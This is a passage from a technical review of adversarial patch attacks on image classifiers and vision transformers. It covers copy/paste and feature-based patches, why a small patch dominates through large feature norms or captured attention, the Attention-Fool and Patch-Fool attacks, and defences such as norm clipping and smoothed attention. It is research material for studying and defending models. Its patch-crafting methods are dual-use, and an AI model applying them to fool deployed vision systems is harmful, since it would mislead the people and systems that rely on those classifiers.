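People also made several of the choices that led to the result. They decided which motif in the patches was important and which objects resembled it, and allowed themselves up to ten natural pictures for each attack. The examples they show are the six images, out of 50, in which the target's confidence rose most. Casper and colleagues describe the evaluation as a proof of concept.

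### Removing the person from the search

Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, used a program to choose the object. It first makes synthetic patches with BigGAN for a given pair of classes. It runs these patches and about 265,000 natural pictures through the attacked network, a ResNet18, and compares their features just before the final layer. It selects the 300 natural pictures with the most similar features, leaving out any that the network might label as the target class, then tests each one as a patch and returns the ten best.

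The program found working natural patches for all nine ImageNet copy/paste attacks known to the researchers, including the bee and the traffic light. Most of these patches resembled the objects that people had picked, so the original choices were not just lucky guesses. The researchers did not count a fourth attack from the 2021 paper, which aimed to make the model classify traffic lights as flies, because its examples had failed.

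They then ran the search on 5,000 pairs of classes that the network often confuses. For example, pictures of cats made the network label envelopes as "carton", and pictures of young children made it label tandem bicycles as "tricycle". But most of the natural patches were weak, and only 6.9% of the 50,000 pictures produced the target class at least half the time. As a control, the researchers screened patches cut from photographs of the target class in the same way, and 10.4% succeeded. The control did far better here than in the 2021 experiment, probably because the classes were similar, the patches covered about 15% of the image, and the program kept only the best candidates.

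Natural patches almost stopped working when the classes were unrelated. The researchers tried to get ten kinds of clothing misclassified as ten traffic-related objects, such as a fire engine. The synthetic patches usually succeeded on more than half of the images, but only one of the 1,000 natural patches did. Either the search missed better pictures, or much of the synthetic patches' effect comes from something that similar-looking photographs lack. If the second explanation is right, the visible content of a patch can be a poor guide to why it works.

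Another way to test the interpretations is to plant the association in advance. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, trained a network to make 12 specific mistakes, such as answering "cicada" whenever a picture contains a fork. They then used nine methods to generate pictures that might reveal the triggers, and asked 100 people per method to pick each trigger from eight options, where guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Generator-based patches and the automated copy/paste search were among the best methods, but none of the nine led people to the right answer more than half the time. Planted associations tend to be unusually strong, so finding a model's accidental ones may be harder.

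### Scoring a patch by the model's features

Attacks with generators still score a patch by the classifier's final answer. In *Optimal Transport Based Adversarial Patch to Leverage Large Scale Attack Transferability*, Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues (2024) went back to optimising pixels, but scored a universal patch by how well it gives any picture the kind of features that the model normally computes for the target class.

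The program runs many pictures of the target class, say bird houses, through the network and stops just before the last layer. Each picture yields one list of features $h$, which is a point in a space with many dimensions, and together the pictures form a cloud of points. Pictures with the patch in them form another cloud. The loss is the smallest average squared distance over which the program would have to move the points to turn one cloud into the other. For two clouds of $n$ points each, it is

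$$W_2^2 = \min_{\sigma} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left\| h(x_i) - h(y_{\sigma(i)}) \right\|^2$$

where the $x_i$ are patched pictures, the $y_j$ are pictures of the target class, and $\sigma$ pairs each patched picture with a different target picture. Suppose there is only one feature, with values 1 and 4 for the patched pictures and 3 and 6 for the bird houses. Pairing 1 with 3 and 4 with 6 gives an average squared distance of 4, while the other pairing gives 13, so the loss is 4. A faster version projects the clouds onto 500 random lines and matches the points along each line in order.

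An earlier approach, designed for faint perturbations, moves every image's features towards those of a single target picture. Labarbarie and colleagues adapted it to patches and found that success depended heavily on which picture they chose. With three different target pictures, patches computed on one network had average success rates of 1.7%, 8.3% and 0.1% on other models. A patch aimed at the whole cloud of features reached 16%.

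They also reran several earlier attacks with the same training procedure, using patches that covered roughly 10% to 16% of the image. The table gives each method's average targeted success on models not used to compute the patch, using the best source models for that method.

| Method | What the program adjusts | What it scores | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labarbarie and colleagues | Pixels | Distance to the target class's features | 22.6% |
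| Brown and colleagues | Pixels | Probability of the target class | 15.5% |
| Single target picture | Pixels | Distance to one picture's features | 13.6% |
| Casper and colleagues | Generator's internal features | Probability of the target class | 3.8% |
| Doan and colleagues | Generator's input | Probability of the target class | 2.1% |
| Picture of a real target object | Nothing | Nothing | 1.4% |

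Both generator methods perform far worse than plain pixel optimisation here, although Labarbarie and colleagues chose the settings, which may not suit these methods. A patch can evidently look like a natural object without relying on features that other models share.

An experiment by Labarbarie and colleagues helps explain why the score matters. They took Swin-T, a vision transformer, and replaced its last layer with a newly trained one that was just as accurate. This left the features $h$ unchanged and altered only the weights $w_k$ that turn them into logits. Patches optimised on the final answer lost nearly half their success, while those optimised on features lost almost none. An ordinary patch therefore relies partly on one particular set of final weights, even though another set can classify clean pictures equally well.

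The success rate also depends on which layers the features come from. On the Swin models, features from just before the last layer gave an average success rate of 21.1%, and those from an earlier stage gave 17.3%. Combining the two raised the rate to 23.5%, but adding a third, still earlier stage lowered it to 14.7%.

The feature-based loss makes patches transfer better, but it requires many pictures of the target class. The patches became more successful as Labarbarie and colleagues added more pictures.

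## Why can a small patch outweigh the rest of the image in a convolutional network?

A patch that covers a twentieth of a photograph of a banana can determine the label the network assigns, even though the banana is still in view and the network still computes features from it. Brown and colleagues looked for the reason in how people train classifiers. Yu and colleagues found a more specific reason in how convolutional networks combine information from different parts of an image, and they tested it by altering the networks.

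### The salience hypothesis

Brown and colleagues believed that training with one label per image makes a classifier identify the most salient item, and that a patch wins by being more salient than any real object. They therefore predicted that a toaster patch would make an object detector, which labels many regions of a picture separately, report a toaster at the patch's position without changing its labels elsewhere.

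The claim about training is easier to test than the claim about salience, which first requires deciding what to measure. If training with one label per image taught a network to pick out one item early on, its features should contain little trace of the others. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) found many traces of other items. Karjauv applied the final layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 to each image location separately and collected the top labels. Some images have several valid labels, and the collected labels included 92.0% of all those that human annotators had accepted. The network's single answer for the whole image matched an accepted label 86.1% of the time.

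Karjauv also trained networks from scratch on artificial pictures of three to five geometric symbols, each labeled with one of its symbols chosen at random. At 94% of the locations that contained a symbol, the convolutional network, a ResNet-18, predicted a symbol that was somewhere in the picture, though not necessarily at that location. The experiment can't rule out the salience hypothesis, both because of this loose scoring and because random labels don't train a network to prefer conspicuous symbols. But the ImageNet results suggest that evidence for several objects survives until the end of the network, where a single operation merges it.

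### How average pooling merges the locations

That operation is global average pooling. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 produces a grid of 7 by 7 feature vectors. The network averages these 49 vectors into one list of features and computes the logits from it. If $h_i$ is the feature vector at location $i$ and $N$ is the number of locations, the logit of class $k$ is

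$$z_k = w_k \cdot \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i\right) + b_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(w_k \cdot h_i + b_k\right)$$

The two sides are equal because a weighted sum of an average is the average of the weighted sums. Every location therefore has its own logit for every class, and the logit for the whole image is their mean. Leaving out the offset, a location's contribution depends on two things:

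$$w_k \cdot h_i = \|w_k\|\,\|h_i\|\cos\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the feature vector and the weights for class $k$. The cosine measures how well the features match the class and cannot exceed one, but the feature norm $\|h_i\|$ has no such limit. Because the network averages over locations, a few very large values can outweigh many ordinary ones. If it instead counted which class scored highest at each location, four locations could never outweigh sixteen.

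Suppose an object fills 16 of the 49 locations and a patch affects four. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each class's weights have length one and that each location's vector either matches one class perfectly or supports neither class.

| Part of the image | Locations | Norm at each | Total for the true class | Total for the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 16 | 2 | 32 | 0 |
| Background | 29 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
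| Patch | 4 | 9 | 0 | 36 |

The target scores 36 and the object 32, or 0.73 and 0.65 after dividing by 49. The patch occupies only 8% of the locations, but its vectors are four and a half times as long as the object's, so the target scores higher even though the patch has not weakened the evidence for the object.

In real feature maps, many of the locations that overlap an object favour the wrong class. Karjauv found that ResNet-50 labelled 80.3% of images correctly but ranked the true class first at only 33.7% of these locations. Presumably the mistaken locations favour many different classes, so their errors don't add up to a high score for any one class. A targeted patch, however, can push all the locations it reaches towards the same wrong class.

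Averaging can also hide an object when there is no attack. ImageNet-A is a collection of natural photographs that classifiers usually get wrong, and ResNet-50 labelled only 7.2% of them correctly in Karjauv's test. The true class still ranked first in at least one location in 38.9% of the photographs. One location is a lenient standard, but the gap suggests that in many of these failures there was some evidence for the right answer and averaging diluted it.

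Not every convolutional network pools this way. VGG16, which misclassified the tabletop scene as a toaster, passes its final grid through layers with separate weights for each location. The equation above doesn't hold for VGG16, although large features can still produce large logits. But three of the five networks used to compute the toaster sticker (Inception v3, ResNet50 and Xception) do use average pooling.

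### Why a patch mostly affects nearby locations

An attacker could in principle avoid large norms by changing all 49 vectors slightly. A faint perturbation of the whole image can do this, but a patch can change only the pixels it covers, and in a convolutional network those pixels have little influence on distant locations.

In a deep network, the receptive field of a feature vector may cover the whole picture. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) showed that most of the influence comes from near the centre of this area. Pixels near the centre have more influence because they have more routes through the network to the output. For example, if ten layers each add up pairs of neighbouring values, starting from a single row of pixels, an output depends on 11 pixels. The middle pixel has 252 times as much influence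 as the pixel at either end, because it has 252 routes to the output and an end pixel has only one.

As layers are added, the pattern of influence approaches a bell curve, or Gaussian. The full receptive field grows in proportion to the number of layers $n$, but the width of the bell curve grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. Making a network four times as deep makes the full receptive field about four times as wide, but the bell curve only twice as wide. Luo and colleagues call the central area with noticeable influence the effective receptive field.

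Their proof covers simple stacks of layers whose weights are all equal or drawn at random. Extending it to common networks, which set negative values to zero between layers, requires further assumptions about independence. Training widens the effective field. In a network for labelling street scenes with a full receptive field 505 pixels across, training increased the effective field from about 100 pixels to almost 150. For ResNet-50, Yu and colleagues measured an effective radius of 71 pixels, so a patch's influence spreads well beyond its edges but still fades with distance.

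### How large the norms have to be

Yu and colleagues used this to estimate how much a universal patch must change the largest feature vector in order to win. Let $h_i$ be the feature vector in the clean picture and $\Delta_i$ the change that the patch causes at that location. For the attack to succeed, the target's logit must exceed that of the true class:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (h_i + \Delta_i)\cdot(w_{\text{target}} - w_{\text{true}}) + b_{\text{target}} - b_{\text{true}} > 0$$

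The estimate follows in four steps.

1. The offsets $b$ are usually small, and a clean picture gives almost no support to the target class. Ignoring both leaves
$$\sum_i \Delta_i\cdot(w_{\text{target}} - w_{\text{true}}) > \sum_i h_i \cdot w_{\text{true}}$$

2. Assume that the two lists of weights are at right angles, which is roughly true in common networks, and that the target's list is no longer than the true class's, whose length is $W$. The difference between the lists then has a length of at most $\sqrt{2}\,W$, so the left side can be at most $\sqrt{2}\,W\sum_i\|\Delta_i\|$. The patch reaches this maximum only if it raises the target and lowers the true class with perfect efficiency.

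3. Assume that every clean feature vector points exactly towards the true class. The right side becomes $W\sum_i\|h_i\|$, and the condition simplifies to
$$\sqrt{2}\,\sum_i\|\Delta_i\| > \sum_i\|h_i\|$$

4. Let $M$ be the sum of all the changes divided by the largest one. If the patch changed a few locations equally and left the others alone, $M$ would be the number of locations it changed. Dividing both sides by $N$ and rearranging gives
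$$\frac{\max_i\|\Delta_i\|}{\operatorname{mean}_i\|h_i\|} > \frac{N}{\sqrt{2}\,M}$$

The fewer locations a patch changes, the larger the feature vectors it has to produce. With 49 locations, a patch that changed all of them equally would need a ratio of 0.7, one that changed four would need 8.7, and one that changed a single location would need almost 35.

To estimate $M$, Yu and colleagues needed to know how the changes spread over the grid. They wrote each change as the average gradient along a straight path from the clean picture to the patched one, multiplied by the change in the pixels. They replaced that average gradient with the effective receptive field, which assumes that a universal patch changes the features in much the same way in any picture. They report that experiments support this assumption. For a patch covering 5% of the image, they obtained a minimum ratio of 2.2, which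 corresponds to an $M$ of about 16 on a 7 by 7 grid.

This figure is an estimate, although Yu and colleagues call it a lower bound. Step 2 cannot set the requirement too high, because it gives the patch every advantage, but Step 3 can, because it gives the object every advantage. In the worked example, the patch changes four locations, so the formula gives a required ratio of 8.7. But if the patch covers background, a ratio of about 6.8 is enough, because the rest of the background contributes nothing to the true class. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that neither extreme usually occurs in practice, and they justify the figure by its agreement with experiment.

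### Measurements in ResNet-50

They tested the estimate on ImageNet pictures, placing a patch made by Karmon and colleagues' method at random positions. The ratio exceeded 2.2 in 99.2% of the pictures. This alone would be modest support for the theory, because a low minimum is easy to exceed. But the measurements also matched the analysis's prediction of where the changes should occur. The change was largest at the centre of the patch and fell away roughly in a bell curve. The largest norm was also clearly higher in a patched picture than in a clean one.

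The patch's effect grows as the network processes the image. Yu and colleagues compared the change at the patch's centre with the average norm of clean feature vectors at the end of each of ResNet-50's four main stages. The ratio was 1.05 after the first stage, then 1.80, 2.98 and 3.39. The change is therefore about as large as an ordinary feature vector early in the network, and later layers amplify it. The optimisation finds a pattern that becomes dominant as it passes through the layers, which makes unusually strong colours or edges a less likely explanation for the patch's influence.

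Yu and colleagues also offer a partial explanation for the large norms in earlier layers. They calculated the input a convolutional layer needs to produce a given output, and found that each output value's influence on that input falls off exponentially with distance. Large features in one small area of the output therefore suggest large features near the same place in the input. This argument is looser than the one for the final layer, and they say only that the input "may" have large features there.

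*PatchGuard* also relies on this effect in networks with small receptive fields. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) presents maps in which a patch on a face is brighter than nearly everything else. Those maps plot the square of the feature norm, so a vector three times as long as its neighbours looks nine times as strong.

Large norms are also compatible with the puzzling result of Karmon and colleagues, whose sensitivity test rarely highlighted the patch. With average pooling, the gradient of the logit $z_k$ with respect to any vector in the final grid is $w_k/N$, whatever the vector's length. A patch can therefore supply most of the target's logit without making the network unusually sensitive to further changes there. This is only part of the explanation, because earlier layers can still make pixel gradients vary across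 the image.

### Clipping the norms as a causal test

Large feature norms could be a side effect of a successful attack rather than the reason for it. To find out, one can limit the norms and see whether patches still work. Yu and colleagues did this with an operation they call feature norm clipping, which replaces each vector $h_i$ with

$$h_i' = \frac{h_i}{\|h_i\|}\,\min\left(\|h_i\|,\; \alpha\,\operatorname{mean}_j\|h_j\|\right)$$

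A vector longer than $\alpha$ times the average length shrinks to that limit but keeps its direction, and shorter vectors don't change. In the worked example, the norms add up to 97, so the average is about 1.98. With $\alpha = 1$, each patch vector shrinks from 9 to 1.98, while the object's vectors barely change. The target now scores about 8, against about 32 for the object, although the patch's features still point towards the target.

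Yu and colleagues inserted this step after every main block of three ImageNet networks. The step has no trainable parameters and adds about 5% to ResNet-50's computation, but they had to run the training images through the altered networks to update the averages that some layers use to rescale features. They then computed new toaster patches against the clipped networks to test an attack adapted to the clipping. The table shows accuracy with $\alpha = 1.1$ against patches made by Brown and colleagues' method.

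| Network | Clean images, original | Clean images, clipped | Under attack, original | Under attack, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 73.3% | 0.3% | 59.6% |
| Inception-v3 | 77.9% | 74.3% | 0.4% | 59.6% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 71.6% | 65.5% | 4.7% | 49.5% |

Patches made with Karmon and colleagues' method gave nearly the same results, and ResNet-50 scored 59.5% against them. The choice of toaster as the target class doesn't explain the gain either. With $\alpha = 1$, ResNet-50 scored 58.3% against toaster patches and between 55.7% and 63.3% against patches targeting a black swan, a water jug and a paper towel.

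This is strong evidence that large norms account for much of the patch's effect. If they were only a by-product, the optimisation should have found patches that worked about as well without them. However, clipping also shortens strong vectors from real objects, which probably accounts for some of the lost clean accuracy, and it changes the input to every later layer. It shrinks the gradient that reaches the patch too, so the new patches may have failed partly because they were harder to optimise, and a stronger search might find better ones.

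A higher $\alpha$ or fewer clipping steps improve accuracy on clean pictures, but accuracy under attack drops if $\alpha$ is too high and there are too few steps. Yu and colleagues recommend many steps with $\alpha$ between 1.0 and 1.1. The patch's influence grows from stage to stage, so it makes sense to restrain it repeatedly rather than only at the final grid.

Wei, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model*, tested clipping independently while evaluating a rival defence. Under attacks designed to account for the clipping, a clipped Inception-v3 classified 61.3% of pictures correctly against one kind of patch and 64.8% against another. The test used only pictures that the undefended network got right, so these figures are not directly comparable with Yu and colleagues' slightly lower ones. The clipped network classified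 91.0% of the clean pictures correctly, so it kept about 67% to 71% of its accuracy under attack, compared with about 80% in Yu and colleagues' test.

### Where clipping stops working

Clipping limits how much each location can contribute, but it doesn't help when the object itself contributes very little. Yu and colleagues show that the clipped network still misclassified a picture of chocolate sauce, probably because the sauce has little texture and produces short feature vectors. In the earlier arithmetic, suppose the object fills only four locations with vectors of length 1.5, and the other 41 locations outside the patch have vectors of length 1. Clipping at the average reduces the patch's total from 36 to about 6.8, but the object's total is only 6, so the network still predicts the target class.

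A long, thin patch can also get around the limit, because it reaches more locations and needs a smaller effect at each. Yu and colleagues kept the area at 5% of the image and changed only the shape. Accuracy was 58.3% against a square patch, 58.1% against one twice as wide as high, and 55.4% against one four times as wide as high, which spanned more than 44% of the picture's width. The drop fits the theory but is small, perhaps because even the widest patch covered little of the picture's height.

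The analysis explains a result for image-specific patches less well, because it assumes that a patch has much the same effect in every picture, which may not be true of a patch computed for only one. When Yu and colleagues made patches that had to work anywhere in a single picture, accuracy with clipping fell only to 50.6%. They could not explain why clipping still worked so well. Perhaps any small patch tends to need large norms, whether or not it is universal.

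Some attacks do not seem to rely on large feature norms. Wei and colleagues tested an attack that puts realistic stickers on a picture and searches for the most damaging position, without optimising the stickers' pixels or adapting to the defence. Clipping raised Inception-v3's accuracy under this attack from 39.8% to only 46.5%, and it lowered the accuracy of the face recognition network FaceNet from 42.8% to 39.3%. The stickers are fitted to each picture, so these results are weak evidence about universal patches, but they show that norm clipping can fail to stop an attack.

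*Improving Adversarial Robustness Against Universal Patch Attacks Through Feature Norm Suppressing* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method. The code, which jschenthu released as *FNS*, includes three versions of the method. Judging by their names and settings, one clips the norms as before, and the other two reduce large norms, one with an exponential function and the other with a Gaussian. The code applies all three to an object detector, with patches covering 8% of the image and looser thresholds than for ImageNet classification.

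The original clipping method does not work well on transformers. When Wei and colleagues applied it to Swin-S, the model's scores against the two adaptive attacks rose only from 1.6% and 3.5% to 6.3% and 7.4%. They suggest the method is too closely tailored to convolutional networks, where a patch's influence stays concentrated around its position.

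## How does a patch capture attention in a vision transformer?

ResNet-50 averages the feature vectors from its 49 final locations with equal weight, so a patch needs long feature vectors to outweigh the rest of the image. A transformer also takes averages, but it computes the weights separately for each image. A patch can therefore change both its weight in the other tokens' averages and the information it contributes to them.

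### Queries, keys and values

In each attention layer, the network multiplies every token by three learned matrices to produce three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how strongly the first token draws on the second. The value is the information that passes between them. For tokens $i$ and $j$, with $d_k$ numbers in each query and key, the calculation has three steps:

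$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

The score $s_{ij}$ is a scaled dot product, which is large when the query and key point in similar directions. Softmax turns the scores for one query into attention weights $a_{ij}$ that add up to one. The output $o_i$ is the average of the values, weighted by $a_{ij}$. Each layer runs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel and adds their combined result to the token's existing vector.

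ViT and DeiT add an extra class token that covers no part of the picture, so a picture cut into 196 squares gives 197 tokens. The class token combines information from the other tokens, and the network computes the label from it.

If a query matches all 197 keys equally well, each key receives 1/197 of the attention, or about 0.5%. If a patch then raises one key's score by $s$ and leaves the others unchanged, that key's share becomes $e^s/(e^s + 196)$. The last column of the table shows the result when the network halves every score before applying softmax.

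| Lead of the patch's key | Share of attention | Share with all scores halved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 9% | 2% |
| 5.3 | 50% | 7% |
| 9.9 | 99% | 42% |

When the patch receives 99% of a head's attention, the head's output is almost a copy of the patch's value vector. If every token received equal attention, the patch would need a value vector about 19,000 times as long as the average of the others to contribute as much. A moderate change in an attention score can therefore have the same effect as an enormous change in the vector's length. But a single head has limited influence on the label, because the network has many heads and each token keeps its earlier contents.

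### One adversarial square against matched networks

Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, compared transformers with convolutional networks of similar size. They had found that training techniques alone can change how well a network resists patches, so they used the same training settings within each pair of models, DeiT-small with ResNet50 and DeiT-tiny with ResNet18. DeiT-small classified 79.9% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly, and ResNet50 classified 78.8%.

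Each adversarial patch replaced one square of 16 by 16 pixels, the area of one DeiT token. For each picture, a program adjusted the patch over 10,000 steps to make the correct class less likely. The researchers then measured the fooling rate, the share of pictures a model got wrong, counting only those that both models in the pair had originally classified correctly. In a separate test, they damaged squares with 15 ordinary types of corruption, such as noise and blur, at the highest severity.

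| Model | 96 corrupted squares | 196 corrupted squares | 1 adversarial square | 2 adversarial squares | 4 adversarial squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 18.2% | 49.8% | 30.6% | 59.3% | 87.2% |
| DeiT-small | 7.4% | 38.9% | 61.5% | 95.4% | 100% |
| ResNet18 | 31.6% | 61.3% | 39.4% | 73.8% | 96.1% |
| DeiT-tiny | 14.6% | 55.9% | 63.3% | 95.8% | 100% |

The transformers were more robust to ordinary damage but less robust to adversarial squares. Gu and colleagues attribute both results to attention. A transformer can give a damaged square little weight and rely on the intact ones, but an attacker can optimise a square to receive a lot of weight. Targeted patches, which push a model towards a chosen wrong class, had a fooling rate of 24.9% on DeiT-small and 7.4% on ResNet50.

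Results from two other architectures fit this explanation, although these models differ from DeiT in other ways too. Mixer also cuts the picture into squares but has no attention layers, and its fooling rate was 31.4%, close to that of ResNet50. Swin transformers were about as robust as the convolutional networks. They restrict attention to small windows, which change from layer to layer, so one square cannot immediately influence the whole picture.

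### How much attention did the patches draw?

Gu and colleagues measured attention with a gradient test that works for both convolutional networks and vision transformers, and which Karmon and colleagues had applied to universal patches. It measures how sensitive the score for a class is to each pixel. An adversarial square covering 0.51% of the picture accounted for 0.55% of the total sensitivity for the wrong class in ResNet50 and 2.21% in DeiT-small. The most sensitive pixel lay inside the square in 0.25% of cases for ResNet50 and 9.63% for DeiT-small.

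The patch therefore stood out far more in the transformer, with about four times the sensitivity expected for its area. But by this measure it did not dominate the image, because the most sensitive pixel was outside the patch in about 90% of cases.

Gu and colleagues also examined the DeiT models' attention weights with Attention Rollout, which combines the weights from successive layers to estimate how much each square contributes. In their example pictures, the adversarial square is bright and naturally damaged squares are dim. They state that the weight on an attacked token comes close to one, but they don't report how often this happens or in how many heads.

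### Position and alignment

Patches near the centre of the picture fooled the ResNets more often than patches in the corners. A likely reason is that central pixels have more routes through a convolutional network. The usual position of objects in ImageNet does not explain the difference, because central patches also worked better on pictures whose main object was in a corner. In the DeiT models, the fooling rate was similar at every position, even in pictures with a central object, because any token can interact with any other from the first layer.

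A patch computed for one token is sensitive to small shifts. When Gu and colleagues moved their finished patches by one pixel, the fooling rate was about 0.3% on DeiT-small and 2.4% on DeiT-tiny. When they moved the patches by exactly 16 pixels, the rates were about 8% on DeiT-small and 29% on DeiT-tiny. A 16-pixel shift moves the whole patch into a neighbouring token, while a one-pixel shift splits it between two. The 8% on DeiT-small is still far below the 61.5% that the patches achieved on that model in their original positions, although Gu and colleagues call the realigned patches highly effective.

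Misalignment with the token grid does less harm when the patch is optimised for it. When patches were optimised at random positions, where they could overlap several tokens, the fooling rate on DeiT-small fell only from 61.5% to 47.9%. A patch does not have to match the grid, but it works better if it fills a token completely.

### Smoothed Attention

If a patch wins by taking nearly all the attention, making the weights more even should weaken it. Gu and colleagues tested this with Smoothed Attention, which divides every score by a number $T$ greater than one:

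$$a_{ij}' = \frac{e^{s_{ij}/T}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}/T}}$$

Setting $T = 2$ halves every score and lowers the patch's share from 99% to 42% (last column of the earlier table). Gu and colleagues report that the method made DeiT more robust at several values of $T$ and hardly reduced its accuracy on clean pictures. The method helped Swin very little, perhaps because the windows already limit a patch's reach.

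This supports the idea that concentrated attention contributes to the error. Raising $T$ does not remove the weakness, however, because a patch that increases its lead to 19.7 regains 99% of the attention at $T = 2$. A very large $T$ would prevent any token from dominating, but it would also make the network draw equally on relevant and irrelevant parts of the picture.

### Why ordinary gradients neglect attention

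The patches of Gu and colleagues attracted attention although their objective mentioned only the correct class. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, argue that such an objective misses part of the weakness. A change to a token $x$ affects a head's output in two ways, which the product rule separates:

$$\frac{\partial o_i}{\partial x} = \sum_j a_{ij}\frac{\partial v_j}{\partial x} + \sum_j \frac{\partial a_{ij}}{\partial x}v_j$$

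The first sum covers changes in the values with the attention weights held fixed, and the second covers changes in the weights. Lovisotto and colleagues measured the ratio of the second sum to the first in several ViT and DeiT models. In the first six layers, the median ratio was between about 0.03 and 0.08. It was higher in the last layers, reaching 0.47 in one model, but the gradient has to pass back through the early layers to reach the patch. The program therefore mainly changes the values and treats the attention weights almost as constants.

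Softmax causes much of this imbalance. As a key's score rises, its share of attention $a$ grows at the rate $a(1-a)$, which is 0.005 at a share of 0.5% and 0.25 at a share of 50%. In the example with 197 tokens, raising the lead from 0 to 1 increases the share only from 0.5% to 1.4%, while raising it from 5 to 6 increases the share from 43% to 67%. The gradient at the start therefore gives little indication of the large gains that come later. The rate becomes tiny again once a key has nearly all the attention.

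This makes attention harder to exploit, but a program that takes thousands of steps can still reach the steep part of the curve. That would explain why Gu and colleagues saw bright patches in their attention maps.

### Why one key can attract most queries

A patch that fills one token directly controls one key, but that key is compared with 197 queries. If the queries pointed in many directions, moving the key closer to some of them would move it away from others. For example, moving a key two units to the right adds 2 to its dot product with the query $(1, 0)$ and subtracts 2 from its dot product with $(-1, 0)$. But with the queries $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$, the same move adds 6 to both dot products.

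Lovisotto and colleagues found that in trained models, the queries often form one cluster and the keys another, some distance away. Moving a single key towards the queries can then make it the best match for most of them.

In an experiment with artificial tokens drawn from a normal distribution, the attacker could change each number in one token by at most $\epsilon$. The attack succeeded if more than 95% of the queries gave that token at least 99% of their attention. A smaller $\epsilon$ was enough when the tokens' average was further from zero, when the matrices that produce queries and keys had larger weights, or when the queries and keys had more dimensions.

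The more dimensions a key has, the less each entry has to change to raise the score by a given amount. If every entry of a query is 1, shifting each entry of a key by $\delta$ changes the dot product by $\delta d_k$ and the score by $\delta\sqrt{d_k}$. A lead of 5.3 therefore takes a shift of 0.66 per entry with 64 entries, but only 0.33 with 256. Many small changes add up to a large one, as they do in faint whole-image attacks.

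Training tends to create the other conditions. In the first layer of ViT-B, the combined query and key matrix could multiply a vector's length by up to 61, compared with 0.8 in an untrained network. In DeiT-B, the factor was 175. These factors don't predict which model is easier to attack. DeiT-B had the larger factor in all six layers that the researchers list, yet it withstood their patches better than ViT-B.

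### A loss on the scores before softmax

Lovisotto and colleagues designed an attack called Attention-Fool that rewards the patch for high scores rather than high attention weights. For head $h$ in layer $l$, with $n$ queries and the patch at token $i^*$, the extra objective is

$$L^{hl} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s^{hl}_{j i^*}$$

The attack maximises the average score that the patch's key receives from all the queries. This score is computed before softmax, so its gradient doesn't shrink when the key's share of attention is close to zero or one. The attack maximises the usual cross-entropy loss at the same time, so that the patch also causes a wrong label.

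The program also has to combine scores from many heads and layers. Attention-Fool takes the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, first over the heads in a layer and then over the layers. This gives the most weight to the highest scores. If two heads have average scores of 1 and 5, about 98% of the gradient goes to the second. A plain average would reward small gains everywhere, but complete control of a few heads may do more damage. Raw scores from different heads are not comparable, so the researchers first rescale the queries and keys in each head to an average length of one. Without this step, the extra loss made the attack much less effective. Accuracy under attack on ViT-B was about 80%, compared with 3.1% for cross-entropy alone.

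A variant of the loss counts only the class token's query. The class token is a natural target in ViT and DeiT because the final label comes from it.

### Results on ImageNet

The main experiment used 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with one 16 by 16 pixel patch in the top left corner of each. The attacks were untargeted and took 250 steps. The table gives robust accuracy for attacks with momentum, a technique that carries part of each step's direction into the next. In the last column, the attacks also use the loss for the class token. Models marked 384 take pictures of 384 by 384 pixels, where the patch covers 0.17% of the area instead of 0.5%.

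| Model | Clean accuracy | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy and attention loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 80.6% | 49.0% | – |
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B-384 | 86.4% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-T | 69.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B-384 | 82.0% | 41.7% | 40.6% |

The attention loss removed most of the remaining accuracy on ViT-B-384. On DeiT-B it helped only slightly, and the version of the loss that counts all queries weakened the attack, leaving an accuracy of 19.3%. Improving the optimisation with momentum, without any attention loss, lowered accuracy on ViT-B from 13.5% to 3.1%, a larger drop than adding the attention loss then produced. Some of the apparent robustness of transformers in earlier tests may have come from weak optimisation.

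The patch's position affected how the transformers compared with ResNet50. When the researchers moved the patch to the centre, ResNet50's accuracy fell from 49.0% to 31.1%, while the results for most transformers changed little. With the patch there, DeiT-B-384 was more accurate than ResNet50, at 42.3% under the ordinary attack. It had an advantage because its input image is larger, so the same patch covers a smaller share of it.

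The attack weakened as the patch covered less of a token. With the class-token loss, a 12 by 12 pixel patch reduced ViT-B's accuracy to 6.3%, while an 8 by 8 pixel patch reduced it to 50.1%. On DeiT-B, the same sizes reduced accuracy to 39.2% and 65.3%. The attack also worked on the object detector DETR, whose image features pass through attention layers.

### The loss after softmax in Patch-Fool

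*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar attack, developed at about the same time, but one that optimizes the attention weights directly. The attack first finds the token that receives the most attention in the model's fifth layer when the picture is clean, and replaces that token's square. It then increases the sum of the square's attention weights over all heads, layers and queries, while making the correct class less likely.

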